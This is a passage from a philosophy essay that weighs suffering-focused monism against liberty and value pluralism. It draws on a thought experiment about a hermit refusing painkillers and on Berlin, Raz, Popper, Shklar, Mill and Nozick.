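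Vinding acknowledges that something else could explain these correlations, and that human rights scores are only a rough proxy for suffering and leave out animals. A further problem is that if a human rights score counts the jailing of journalists as a violation, countries with a free press will score well partly by definition. The same rulers may also choose both censorship and torture, so the censorship may not be what causes the torture. Still, Vinding's explanation is credible, because reporters can expose abuses and voters can remove the politicians responsible.

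Of these studies, the largest to measure how people feel is Fischer and Boer's *What Is More Important for National Well-Being* (2011). It pooled published results from 420,599 people in 63 countries, who had filled in questionnaires about psychological distress, anxiety or burnout. Fischer and Boer compared each country's results with its wealth and with an index of individualism based on three existing measures of national values. Their statistical model gave larger samples more weight and adjusted for differences between samples, such as average age and the share of men.

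The table shows the results with wealth held constant and all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. One unit of the normalised index is roughly the typical distance between a country and the average.

| Measure | People | Countries | Average score | Change per extra unit of individualism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General distress | 260,449 | 54 | 16.9 | −2.9 |
| Anxiety at the moment | 15,477 | 28 | 46.5 | −4.6 |
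| Anxiety in general | 20,513 | 24 | 48.7 | −3.3 |
| Emotional exhaustion at work | 124,149 | 25 | 35.0 | −4.1 |

All four differences were statistically significant, although individualism scores existed for only 43 of the 54 countries with data on distress. When the model included individualism, wealth had no significant linear effect on any measure. Fischer and Boer conclude that giving people autonomy does more for their well-being than giving them money, and that money may help mainly by making people freer.

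That conclusion goes further than the data. The index measures a mixture of values, including self-expression and how closely people are bound to their groups, and Fischer and Boer leave open which of these matters. It does not measure legal freedom. A country could also be individualistic and have little anxiety because it has been peaceful for decades or looks after the unemployed, and the model adjusted for neither. In one earlier study of happiness, the effect of individualism disappeared when the researcher controlled for income, but in another it remained.

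The pattern was also uneven. Among the more traditional societies, higher individualism was associated with more distress. Among the most individualistic ones, the improvement levelled off, and anxiety may have risen. Countries often departed from the trend. For example, distress scores averaged 11 in Nigerian samples and 20 in American ones.

Fischer and Boer consider whether people in individualistic countries might understate their distress to look good, while people elsewhere might overstate theirs to attract help for their group. They describe their estimates as conservative for this reason, but the bias would have the opposite effect, making individualistic countries look better than they are.

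The most important limitation here is that Fischer and Boer left out samples of people who had, or were seeking treatment for, psychological or major physical symptoms. This made sense for a study of national averages, but suffering-focused writers care most about people in extreme suffering, and a country could reduce everyday anxiety without helping them.

The evidence makes a good case against tyranny and against governments that nobody can criticise. It shows much less about whether people who are already fairly free would suffer less with more freedom, and least of all about extreme suffering. The case against such governments is enough for Ajantaival to rule out a dictatorship of the compassionate, but not to show that a monist and a liberal will agree about every restriction.

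### A secret dose

Suppose a hermit has a kidney stone. She had one before and found the worst hours unbearable, so she knows what to expect, but she refuses painkillers. Years ago she vowed to meet pain with a clear mind, and the vow is central to the life she has chosen. The only other person for miles is a visiting doctor, who could dissolve a painkiller in her tea. The drug has no side effects, and she would think this stone was smaller than the last. The doctor is about to retire, will never tell anyone and will never do anything similar again.

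None of the usual reasons for respecting autonomy applies here. The hermit will not feel controlled, because she will not know about the drug. The doctor is right about which choice involves less pain. Nobody gains any lasting power, there can be no backlash, and no tradition disappears. If the stone would cause 20 units of suffering without the drug and 2 units with it, someone who cares only about suffering has to conclude that drugging her has the better outcome, and a utilitarian of this kind must also conclude that it is the right thing to do.

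Vinding accepts the principle behind this conclusion, that it is right to reduce suffering the sufferer would find unbearable even if doing so fails to respect a given liberty. He therefore thinks the intrinsic value of liberty has little practical importance, and he concentrates on the effects of liberty.

Some suffering-focused views could support leaving the hermit alone. Knutsson and Vinding focus mainly on severe suffering that the victim does not accept, and she has arguably accepted hers. But this reply makes her choice part of the theory, alongside the intensity of her pain, so anyone who gives it can no longer claim to value choice only for its effects.

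The usual reply is that doctors should follow a firm policy of respecting refusals, because they would do worse by deciding each case separately. Suppose they override *n* refusals and are right in a proportion *p* of them. Each correct decision prevents *b* units of suffering, each mistake causes *c* units, and the resulting fear and mistrust cause *T* units in total. A policy of firm respect then leads to less suffering whenever

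*n*(1 − *p*)*c* + *T* > *npb*.

For example, suppose doctors override 100 refusals and are right in 90 of them, preventing 10 units of suffering each time. The other ten cause 50 units each. The doctors have prevented 900 units and caused 500, so they may think they are doing well. But if 1,000 other patients learn that doctors sometimes drug people secretly, and each suffers one unit from worry or from avoiding treatment, the total harm rises to 1,500 units, which is more than the 900 prevented. Respecting every refusal would have been better, even though the doctors were usually right.

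The numbers are invented, but Vinding gives reasons to think that real calculations often go wrong in this direction. Large groups can cooperate only if people are fairly predictable. In experiments, participants were less willing to trust and cooperate with someone who decided by calculating case by case. People also tend to judge an action by the general rule it seems to follow, so one justified exception can set a bad precedent. Governments have the added problem of bias, since officials who calculate whether to allow a speech are unlikely to be fair to a political opponent.

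This is a strong argument for constitutional rights and for strict rules about consent in medicine, but it protects the hermit much less. The doctor can agree that a strict rule is the best policy and still see that this one secret exception would reduce suffering, since by stipulation it adds nothing to *T*. If the doctor keeps the rule anyway, the result is worse by the only measure a monist about suffering recognises.

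A monist can answer that no real doctor could be so certain. People who are willing to deceive others when they feel sure will sometimes do so when they are wrong, so the best doctors would not even consider it. This is sound advice for doctors, but it is an odd explanation of what would be wrong with drugging the hermit. It treats the doctor's main fault as overconfidence, whereas the hermit would presumably complain that the decision was hers to make.

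### Respect that depends on the facts

The hermit's complaint raises the main philosophical objection, which is that an instrumental defence makes respect for persons conditional. If the doctor left the tea alone and later explained, "I would have drugged you, but you might have found out," the hermit would have got what she wanted. She could still feel insulted, because the doctor treated her refusal as an obstacle that was too risky to remove. Many people think that respecting someone means giving weight to her decisions because they are hers, not only because overriding them tends to go badly.

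Conditional respect also depends on facts about human beings that could change. The case for freedom set out above holds because officials are ignorant, rulers become corrupt, and people resent control. It would weaken if planners became wiser and more honest, or if people came to mind control less. In World B, where other people arrange everyone's choices and nobody suffers, it no longer holds.

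Ajantaival responds to a related worry, that valuing things instrumentally turns people into tools. On an impartial suffering-focused view, every being receives consideration because it can suffer, whether or not it is useful to anyone. This reply is fair, because the view treats the hermit's freedom as a tool, not the hermit herself. But she could still object that the doctor cares about her pain and not about her judgement. The fact that instrumental value can be enormous does not help either, because it depends on circumstances, as with an umbrella that is extremely valuable in a storm and useless the next day.

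Vinding compares rights to anaesthetics, as a technology that has proved very good at preventing suffering. The comparison shows why someone who cares only about consequences would support effective rights. It also illustrates the objection that, if rights matter only as a means of preventing suffering, there is no reason to respect them when they prevent none, just as there is no reason to give an anaesthetic to a patient who cannot feel anything.

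The difficulty remains if freedom is tied to well-being instead of suffering. Intropi notes that the link between force and lack of endorsement is empirical, and that people can come to endorse what others force them to do. Someone who began swimming under threat might learn to love it. If endorsement is the reason for leaving people free, that reason seems weaker in such a case. Intropi still argues, on epistemic grounds, that freedom is valuable as such and not only for the particular good options it includes. This widens the range of freedoms worth protecting, but their value still comes from what they contribute to well-being.

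But respecting freedom unconditionally also causes harm, often to other people. Vinding cites Clark Wolf's argument that governments may override some otherwise legitimate property rights if exercising them would cause significant suffering to future generations. Few people would tell those generations that an owner's freedom must be respected however much they suffer. Vinding thinks a position becomes less plausible the more extreme suffering it would allow for the sake of liberty itself.

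This consideration is powerful when one person's freedom causes another person's agony. It has much less force in the hermit's case, because both the pain and the choice are hers. The objection to conditional respect is therefore strongest when people are deciding about their own lives. I think it succeeds there, because an account based only on suffering cannot explain what the hermit would lose.

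Someone who gives priority to reducing suffering can respond that respect for persons also matters in itself, since this priority allows for other values. But they can then no longer claim that only suffering matters, and they must decide how much weight to give respect relative to suffering. If reducing unbearable suffering always comes first, as Vinding holds, the doctor should still drug the tea.

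## Many values with no common scale

If the doctor secretly drugs the hermit's tea, a pluralist can say that the hermit loses her say over her own body, which mattered for its own sake, and that the relief does not restore it. Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), first delivered as a lecture at Oxford in 1958, is the best-known defence of this way of thinking.

Berlin distinguished negative liberty, the area in which a person can act without interference from others, from positive liberty, which is being in control of one's own life. He thought both were genuine values, but he distrusted people who claimed to know what somebody's "real" self wanted. The doctor might say that the hermit's rational self wants the painkiller, that her vow is a kind of captivity, and that the drug therefore sets her free. Berlin was willing to give up some or all of his own freedom to prevent widespread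 misery, and thought he ought to feel guilty if he were never willing to do so. But he insisted that "a sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed", so someone who gives up freedom to relieve misery has less freedom afterwards, even if the exchange was right.

### Goods that collide

Many of Berlin's examples are ordinary. Governments restrict freedom for the sake of other values when they force children to go to school or forbid public executions. A destitute peasant needs medicine more than personal liberty, and needs it first. In his 1988 lecture *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, Berlin adds that total liberty for wolves means death for lambs, and that strict justice leaves no room for mercy. In a short 1994 credo, quoted in the online magazine Persuasion, he observes that truth can conflict with happiness, as when someone learns she has an incurable disease.

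Berlin thought these conflicts were unavoidable, and called a world in which all good things coexist "conceptually incoherent". This is plausible for justice and mercy, since a judge cannot both impose the full sentence a criminal deserves and let him off part of it. It is less plausible for freedom and the absence of agony, since the fourth world, which has both, is coherent. If real societies cannot achieve it, that is because of human bodies, scarce resources and the things people do to one another, and some of these could change. Berlin's argument therefore doesn't show that the conflict between freedom and preventing agony is permanent.

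Berlin also thought that denying such conflicts was dangerous. Suppose a ruler believes that a society without misery or conflict is possible and would last for ever. Almost any sacrifice to create it would seem worthwhile, because its benefits would have no limit. But people are killed for a perfect society that never arrives. Berlin blamed the belief in a final solution, "more than any other", for the slaughter of individuals in the name of justice, progress or the happiness of future generations.

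Berlin does not compare enough cases to support "more than any other", and conquerors have killed vast numbers of people for land and plunder. His account also combines beliefs that people can hold separately. Ajantaival, for example, assumes that only suffering matters for its own sake, yet he wants strong protection against rulers who claim to know best. Certainty about the means seems to cause much of the harm. Still, certainty is more dangerous in someone with a single value, because their only objection to a cruel plan would be that it might cause more suffering than it prevents.

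### What remains after a choice

In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed Agamemnon, who in Greek legend must either sacrifice his daughter or abandon the military expedition he commands. Williams argued that someone facing such a conflict of values can act for the best and still have good reason to regret what he did, because deciding to break an obligation does not make it disappear. Philosophers call what is left of the obligation a moral remainder.

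A remainder can make a practical difference. Even if the doctor were right to drug the hermit, he might owe her the truth and an apology. Someone who cares only about suffering would advise him to keep quiet if telling her would do nothing but upset her.

Regret does not prove pluralism, though. Thomas Hurka argued in 1996 that monists can make sense of rational regret too. For example, a doctor who can treat only one of two patients may regret the other's pain, because the first patient's recovery does not lessen it. A monist about suffering has more difficulty explaining regret over something other than suffering, such as the hermit's lost control, except as a useful habit of mind.

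Williams's *Conflicts of values*, an essay in his 1981 book *Moral Luck*, credits Berlin with seeing that people could not eliminate every conflict between values without losing something of value. But Williams worried that pluralists might become rueful spectators while people with narrower aims, or forces unrelated to values, changed society. A theory that told pluralists what to do would help, but Williams did not think one was available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* records that he denied that any ethical theory, together with the facts, could provide a decision procedure for moral reasoning.

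### Varied lives and worthwhile options

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defends "experiments in living" partly because people may discover something useful, but also because different lives suit different people. He compares choosing a life to buying boots, which fit only if they are made to measure or chosen from a whole warehouse, and he thinks people differ even more in their minds than in their feet. He also believes that a sensible person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, even if it is not the best in itself.

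Berlin admired Mill but thought he had confused two ideas. One is that coercion is bad as such, even when it is necessary to prevent something worse. The other is that people need freedom to discover the truth and develop bold, original characters. Berlin doubted the second idea because strict communities, such as the Calvinists of Scotland and New England, had produced many independent-minded people. If freedom were valuable only for building character, a harsh upbringing might do just as well. The idea that coercion is bad as such does not depend on this evidence, and it explains why it is wrong to close "every door but one" to someone, however good the life behind the remaining door.

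In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that autonomy requires adequate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagined two people who lack autonomy because their options are inadequate. A man trapped in a pit has enough food but can decide only such things as when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. A woman on an island makes important decisions all day, but they are all about staying alive because a fierce animal is always hunting her.

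Relieving suffering often makes people freer, as the example of the hunted woman shows. People in constant terror or agony can seldom do much with their lives, so someone who values autonomy has a strong reason to help them. Raz's conditions also explain what is wrong in World B. Its inhabitants lack independence, however varied the planners make their lives.

Raz thought that autonomy requires options that are worthwhile and different from one another. A choice between hundreds of identical houses adds very little to anyone's autonomy. His account leads to pluralism, because if autonomy is valuable and requires a choice among several good but incompatible ways of life, then several such ways of life must exist. It also gives governments a reason to keep good options available as well as to leave people alone.

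Raz's defence of diversity does not easily extend to ways of life that deny their members autonomy. He accepted that a majority could sometimes be justified in gradually assimilating a minority whose culture did not support autonomy, though he thought toleration was often better. Someone who values cultures for their own sake would need a different argument to protect such a minority.

### Neither better nor equal

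Raz's small-improvement test, which the lawyer and the clarinettist illustrated, also applies to public choices. Suppose a town council can fund either a clinic that treats back pain or a school that keeps a minority language alive, and the councillors judge that neither project is better. The clinic's manager then finds a way to treat five more patients a year at no extra cost. If the projects had been equally good, this improvement would make the clinic better, but the councillors still don't think it is. If they are right, the two projects are incommensurable in Raz's sense.

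But the councillors may not know which project is better. If you can't tell which of two distant hills is taller, imagining one of them a metre taller won't help, even though one of them is taller. Ruth Chang answers with an example in which nothing important is hidden. Someone tasting coffee and tea can find that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant cup of tea doesn't taste better than the coffee either. It would be odd to insist that one drink must taste better to her without her knowing it.

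John Broome has suggested a different explanation, that "better than" is vague. The school and the clinic may be a borderline case, as a man with thinning hair is a borderline case of baldness, so that it is neither true nor false that the school is better. If so, the councillors' case involves only the ordinary relation "better than", not a special relation between values.

Chang thinks there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". In a 2002 article she defends it by comparing artists. Mozart seems neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and a small improvement to either would not make him the more creative of the two. Chang then imagines a terrible sculptor who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and who improves in tiny steps until he is as creative as Michelangelo. She argues that a tiny step cannot turn an artist comparable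 with Mozart into one who is not. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even though neither is better and they are not equal.

This argument resembles Ord's series of pains, in which tiny steps lead from agony to a pinprick. Anyone who answered Ord by comparing agony with baldness, and denying that many small steps can establish a conclusion about the whole series, should be wary of Chang's argument too. Her example still makes the simpler point that people can compare some things without a common unit, since Mozart is clearly better than the terrible sculptor even though their arts are very different.

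The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three interpretations of the claim that values are "incommensurable". On the weak one, values have no numerical scale but have a fixed order in every case. On the moderate one, they have neither a scale nor a fixed order, but people can still compare them in particular situations. On the radical one, they cannot be compared at all, and a person can only "plump" for one of them. Isaiah Berlin rejected a fixed order and sometimes wrote as if he held the radical view, but everything he wrote from the 1930s onwards is consistent with the moderate one. The moderate view is also more credible than the radical one, because few people would find it hard to choose between saving someone from torture and giving a language school new carpets.

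### Whether choosing reveals a weighting

A monist may reply that this makes no difference, because everyone still has to choose. A council that funds the school has shown that it values the language more than the relief of back pain. An observer who sees enough of its decisions can work out how much weight it gives each value.

The reply is strongest when decisions conflict. Let a policy's value be the freedom it leaves minus *w* times the suffering it leaves, as on a common scale, and suppose a government makes two decisions:

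| Decision | Freedom at stake | Suffering at stake | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts a drug law | Loses 10 units | Prevents 5 units | *w* is at least 2 |
| Rejects a safety rule | Would lose 4 units | Would prevent 6 units | *w* is at most ⅔ |

No value of *w* fits both decisions. If the government had reversed both, it would have lost 4 units of freedom instead of 10 and prevented 6 units of suffering instead of 5. A government that refuses to think about weights may therefore end up with less freedom and more suffering than necessary.

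A pluralist should accept this criticism. Choices that waste both freedom and chances to prevent suffering are bad by both values, so avoiding them does not require a correct way to weigh one against the other. But choosing one option doesn't show that the other would have been a mistake. The councillors who fund the school may agree that funding the clinic would also have been reasonable.

Suppose that preventing one unit of suffering can reasonably be valued at anything from 1 to 4 units of freedom, and that one policy is better than another only if it comes out ahead at every value in that range. A restriction that removes 10 units of freedom is then better than no restriction if it prevents 15 units of suffering, which are worth at least 15 units of freedom. It is worse if it prevents only 2 units, which are worth at most 8. If it prevents 5 units, they may be worth anything from 5 to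 20, so neither policy is better. Preventing 5.5 units instead of 5 improves the restriction but still does not make it better than no restriction, which is the pattern that Raz's test detects.

This model shows that people can reason consistently without a single weight. But it still assumes that freedom and suffering can be measured in units, and someone has to decide which range of weights is reasonable. Berlin objected to treating moral decisions as slide-rule calculations, and he might have said that this model only makes the calculation less precise. In many cases the reasons are not numerical at all. If the hermit refused painkillers for her small child's kidney stone, most people would want the doctor to treat him because the vow was hers and not his, even if his pain was the same as hers and the vow was central to her life.

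Monists have a better argument about institutions. Officials who make thousands of similar decisions will probably avoid waste and favouritism more easily if they choose one weight for freedom relative to suffering and keep to it. Pluralists can agree, provided the officials remember that they could reasonably have chosen another. Even if only one weight were correct, that would not establish monism, because freedom and suffering would still be two values on one scale.

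### Does pluralism support liberalism?

Berlin linked pluralism to liberalism through choice. If genuine values conflict, there may be no single right answer, and an official can't justify coercion by saying he is making people choose correctly. People also care deeply about such choices, and making them is central to being a moral agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this last claim does not strictly follow from pluralism.

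Without it, pluralism removes one excuse for overruling the townspeople but does not give a ruler a reason to let them decide. If neither the clinic nor the school is the single right choice, a ruler who picks one for the whole town makes no greater mistake than the townspeople would by choosing for themselves.

The political philosopher John Gray drew a more radical conclusion in his 1995 book on Berlin. If no value has priority everywhere, a society might reasonably put piety or social harmony ahead of individual liberty. Gray accepts pluralism, so he thinks liberals should stop claiming their principles are valid for everyone.

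Values also conflict within societies, which is one difficulty for Gray. A government that puts piety first will rule over people who would rather be artists or sceptics, and pluralism gives it no grounds for telling them they are wrong. But this shows only that the government lacks one justification. Defenders of liberalism have tried to provide a stronger argument.

George Crowder originally argued that pluralism alone was enough to justify liberalism. On his account, people who take many values seriously should want a society with room for many of them, and individuals need independent judgement to choose well when values conflict. A critic could answer that a variety of illiberal societies, each devoted to different values, might preserve just as many across the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crowder now holds that pluralism justifies liberalism only under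 modern historical conditions. Raz similarly argued that people in a society organised around individual choice can flourish only by being autonomous.

William Galston relies on what he calls "expressive liberty", freedom from interference that would stop people living by their deepest beliefs about what gives life value. He would let communities follow illiberal customs if their members had a real opportunity to leave. To have that opportunity, members must know about other ways of life, be able to assess them and have the skills to live elsewhere.

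Crowder and Galston would protect different things. Consider a religious community that takes its children out of school at 14. If the state allows this, the country keeps a distinctive way of life, but the children may have fewer options. If the state requires more schooling, the children gain options, but the community may disappear. A liberal who cares most about autonomy will tend to favour more schooling, while one who cares most about a diversity of ways of life will tend to leave the community alone. Pluralism explains why both losses matter but doesn't determine which is worse. The case for liberalism also needs Berlin's claim about moral agency, or something like it. Many people will find that claim plausible, but it is a separate moral commitment.

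### Avoiding extremes of suffering

Berlin's remark that the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering seems to give one value the priority that he elsewhere denied to all of them. The obligation is narrower than a general rule to minimise suffering. It concerns extremes, so it gives no priority to sore feet or disappointment. It is public, so individuals remain free to devote their lives to music or mathematics. And avoiding extremes does not require reducing total suffering as far as possible. *Berlin*, a 1997 Los Angeles Times article, blurs this last point by attributing to him the idea of a society that would "try to minimize suffering".

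The rest of the passage in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* also counts against a strict reading. Berlin accepts that wars and even assassinations may be necessary in desperate situations, but he warns that their results are seldom what people expect. He recommends compromises in which values give way to one another to different degrees in different situations. He even suspects that utilitarian solutions, though sometimes wrong, do good more often than not. His aim is a "precarious equilibrium" that prevents desperate situations and intolerable choices. For example, a government that keeps food reserves may never have to decide whether to seize grain by force during a famine.

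The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this priority to Berlin's humanism, the belief that human beings matter most and that avoiding harm to them comes first. The priority does not follow from pluralism alone, but a pluralist could also defend it on practical grounds. People with very different ideals can usually agree that torture and starvation are terrible, and people who suffer either can do little to pursue their own ideals. Governments are also better at preventing famines than at making people wise or creative.

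The position is consistent if "first" means that a government should normally start by preventing extreme suffering and needs a very good reason to do anything else. This is compatible with Berlin's denial that any value always overrides the others, because even a strong presumption can sometimes be overridden. In the model with a range of weights, the range for extreme suffering might begin so high that preventing it would be better in nearly every real case. Freedom and diversity would still count in those cases, and a government that restricted them would owe people an explanation.

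The position is inconsistent if "first" means lexical priority, which allows no exceptions. Vinding can criticise the looser version for allowing exceptions without saying when they are justified. This is a real weakness, and a politician could exploit it. Like a defender of a threshold, a pluralist also has to say roughly where extreme suffering begins. But a blurred boundary is less of a problem for the pluralist, because nothing switches from negligible to overriding at that point.

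The looser version is least satisfactory when a government could prevent extreme suffering by inflicting it. Suppose that torturing one prisoner would save ten people from equally terrible torture. An obligation to avoid extremes of suffering seems to support torturing the prisoner, and judging each case separately does not rule it out. Yet in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin describes the rules against torture and punishment without trial as absolute barriers, which no court or ruler could abolish by a formal procedure. To hold both views, he needs to distinguish ranking values from limiting what anyone may do to a person.

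## Liberal answers: preventing cruelty and respecting rights

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher best known for his work on scientific method, called *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) part of his "war effort" against totalitarian ideas. In a note to its fifth chapter, he listed what he considered the three most important principles of humanitarian ethics. The first is tolerance of everyone who is not intolerant and does not spread intolerance, which includes respecting other people's moral decisions. The second is that "all moral urgency has its basis in the urgency of suffering or pain". The third is the fight against tyranny, by which he meant protecting the other two principles through laws and institutions rather than relying on kind rulers.

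Popper did not say in this note which principle should give way when they conflict. In the hermit's case, the urgency of pain is a reason to drug her tea, and respect for her moral decisions is a reason not to. He proposed replacing the utilitarian slogan "Maximize happiness" with "Minimize suffering", but he called minimizing suffering one of the fundamental principles of public policy, "admittedly not the only one".

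### Misery as a public matter

Popper wanted governments to fight misery and leave happiness mostly to individuals. His moral reason was that someone who is suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while someone who is doing well makes no similar appeal for more happiness. He also had practical reasons. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he thought people could agree to fight poverty, unemployment, war and disease because they know misery from experience, while new forms of happiness are only theoretical. A government can clean up a contaminated well without knowing how the villagers want to live, but it would need to know that to make them happier, and its officials would be tempted to impose their own idea of a good life. Like Berlin, Popper also feared that people would use hopes of future happiness to excuse terrible misery on the way to it.

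This is a good reason for caution, but rulers can also promise to end suffering. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, an essay on utilitarianism.com, argues that abolishing suffering throughout the living world would take the kind of utopian planning that Popper hated. And the planners of World B could take away everyone's choices without caring about happiness.

Popper's real protection against such projects was a method he called piecemeal social engineering, in which governments change one institution at a time, watch the results and correct their mistakes. Officials can find out why a reform of unemployment insurance went wrong, but if they remake a whole society at once, they can't tell which change caused which result, and they often silence the critics who might have helped them.

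The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Popper with the term "negative utilitarianism", but neither of his two main notes on suffering uses it. J. J. C. Smart writes in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) that his brother Ninian extracted the view from Popper's remarks. Ninian Smart argued that anyone who took the view seriously would let it override Popper's other principles, even if that meant ending all life. J. J. C. Smart thought this reading of Popper uncharitable, because Popper had at least two other principles and would have been "singularly muddle headed" to be a negative utilitarian as well.

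In another note in the book, Popper also demanded that unavoidable suffering, such as hunger during a food shortage, be shared as equally as possible. Suppose a village of ten can either let one person starve, which causes 50 units of suffering, or share its food so that each person suffers 6 units, for a total of 60. A negative utilitarian must let the one person starve, but Popper's demand counts in favour of sharing the food.

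### The liberalism of fear

The political theorist Judith Shklar (1928–92), who fled the Nazis with her family as a child and later taught at Harvard, started from cruelty, a narrower evil than misery. In *Putting Cruelty First* (1982), she defined it as deliberately inflicting physical pain on a weaker being to cause "anguish and fear". Her essay "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989) widened the definition to include, secondarily, emotional pain.

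Many people hate cruelty without thinking it is the worst vice. Shklar observed that for a traditional Christian the worst is pride, because it rejects God. Someone who thinks cruelty is the worst vice judges it by what it does to the victim, without appealing to anything higher.

Shklar thought that this way of ranking vices led to "an easy acceptance of cultural variety". She took the idea from the sixteenth-century essayist Michel de Montaigne, who noticed that every people seems barbaric to some other people and concluded that nobody's customs were natural. He cared about who was cruel, and he thought Europeans who tortured the living were crueler than cannibals who ate the dead. This argument removes a common excuse for conquering people whose customs look strange. Unlike Mill's argument about experiments in living, it gives no reason to want many ways of life, and it does not protect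 cruel customs.

Cruelty also destroys freedom, even for people who never experience it directly. If the police beat prisoners and nobody investigates, other people will avoid demonstrations and keep their opinions to themselves. Hall (2023), in *Complacent and Conservative?*, stresses that this was central to Shklar's liberalism. She wanted every adult to be able to make as many decisions "without fear or favor" as is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else. Governments are the main danger because they have the most power, so she wanted to divide that power among many bodies, bind officials by law and keep private associations strong enough to resist the government.

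Invernizzi (2026), in *Putting Public Cruelty First*, identifies four features that distinguish public cruelty from private cruelty. The victims are much weaker than those who hurt them, institutions or laws are involved, the suffering is arbitrary or excessive, and it produces widespread fear. A man who torments his brother is cruel, but his cruelty is public in this sense only if institutions are involved, for example because courts routinely let such men go free.

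Shklar put cruelty first, but giving one evil priority is different from thinking that nothing else matters for its own sake. She objected to both the pain of cruelty and the loss of freedom it causes. Hall also points out that she expected free people to disagree a great deal about which vices are worst. *Judith Shklar and the liberalism of fear* (Fives 2020) reads her mature work as monist about both moral conflict and freedom, and as a radical departure from the pluralism of her early work. Putting cruelty first does leave a government with fewer hard choices than Berlin thought it had. But "monist" fits Shklar better if it means only that she thought avoiding cruelty should nearly always take priority when it conflicts with other aims.

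### Does preventing cruelty ask too little?

Samuel Moyn and Katrina Forrester, historians of political thought, criticise Shklar from the left. Moyn calls the liberalism of fear a complacent version of Cold War liberalism. Forrester argues that it reduced political morality to a minimum and weakened the case for redistributing wealth. If torture is the worst thing in politics, citizens of a country that does not practise it may conclude that their government has little left to do.

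Hall replies by pointing to a little-known lecture Shklar gave in 1991. In it she opposed intimidation by private as well as public bodies, and objected to any concentration of social power that makes people afraid of losing their job, health care or education. She wanted to reduce every form of social inequality, as long as this didn't risk greater cruelty. For example, an employer who can deprive a worker's family of medical care can frighten the worker without using physical force. Hall adds that rich democracies haven't solved the problem of public cruelty either, and mentions controversies about police power and immigration control.

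These passages show that Moyn and Forrester underestimate what Shklar wanted from governments. Hall is less successful in answering the political philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni, who argues that the more the liberalism of fear includes, the harder it becomes to distinguish from other liberal theories. If fear of unemployment counts, a government needs to know which fears to remove and who should pay. Hall answers that Shklar wanted to identify what politics must deal with first, not to provide a complete theory. That describes her aim fairly, but it means a minister choosing between shorter hospital queues and better schools will need some other theory.

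Putting cruelty first also leaves out much of the worst suffering. Cancer, burns and earthquakes can cause as much agony as torturers do, although nobody intends it. Montaigne left nature out deliberately. He loved the Roman poet Lucretius but rejected his picture of nature as mindlessly destructive. Shklar explains that this picture would have taken cruelty out of the realm of human choice. If the ten sufferers in World C have a painful disease, a government could abolish cruelty without helping any of them.

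Shklar thought such people had a claim to help. In *The Faces of Injustice* (1990), which Hall quotes, she argued that it is "passively unjust" to do nothing when we can alleviate suffering, "whatever its cause". On this view, a hospital manager who lets patients go without morphine because he can't be bothered to order it is unjust, even if he doesn't want to hurt them. This covers much of the suffering that opposing cruelty leaves out, but only by adding a duty to relieve suffering whether or not anyone was cruel. Shklar also did not want officials to have enough power to correct every passive injustice, because they might use it cruelly. Popper's public aim is broader from the start, since it includes disease.

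### Limits on the pursuit of any good

Popper and Shklar focused mainly on what governments should prevent. Other liberals ask what people may do to one another, even for a good purpose.

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason, though others may warn him, argue with him or beg him to stop. Philosophers call this the harm principle. Not every harm justifies force. Someone who gets a job may make the other applicants miserable, but Mill thought society should protect them only from fraud, treachery or violence. Mill also thought society could compel people to do certain things for others, such as giving evidence in court or saving a life. His principle therefore leaves room for helping people whose suffering nobody caused.

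Mill defended the harm principle by its benefits, which he understood broadly, in terms of people's permanent interests. The hermit could therefore ask him what protects her when an exception to the principle would do more good. She might ask the same of someone who treats reducing suffering as the one overriding aim.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick offered a stricter form of protection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He distinguished treating respect for rights as a goal from treating it as a side constraint. Let *v* be the number of rights a person violates by an action, and *V* the total number that everyone violates as a result of that person's decision.

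- With respect for rights as a goal, he should choose the action with the smallest *V*.
- With rights as side constraints, he must choose an action with *v* = 0, and may pursue his other goals only within that limit.

The two rules give different answers when torturing one prisoner would stop torturers from hurting ten other people. If an official tortures the prisoner, *v* = 1 and *V* = 1. If he refuses, *v* = 0 and *V* = 10. The goal of minimising violations, which Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", supports torture, while a side constraint forbids it. Berlin needed this distinction to combine an obligation to avoid extremes of suffering with an absolute barrier against torture.

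Nozick defended side constraints by pointing out that people live separate lives. It makes sense to put up with the dentist's drill today to avoid a worse toothache next month, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. But no larger being undergoes the prisoner's torture and then enjoys the relief of the other ten. John Rawls had made a similar complaint about utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that utilitarians take a way of choosing that suits one person and apply it to a whole society, and so fail to take seriously the distinction between persons.

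People who give priority to reducing suffering often use the same idea. Popper wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, "and especially not one man's pain by another man's pleasure". But the idea is also a problem for anyone who wants the least total suffering, because if other people's pleasure doesn't compensate the prisoner, their relief doesn't either.

A negative utilitarian can reply that the ten are separate persons too, and each has as strong a complaint as the prisoner. This is a good reply, because the separateness of persons explains why nobody can justify the torture by pretending that the prisoner benefits, but not why his complaint should take priority over theirs. To show that, Nozick also has to claim that torturing someone is worse than failing to stop torture. Many people believe this, but somebody who cares only about how much suffering occurs will not.

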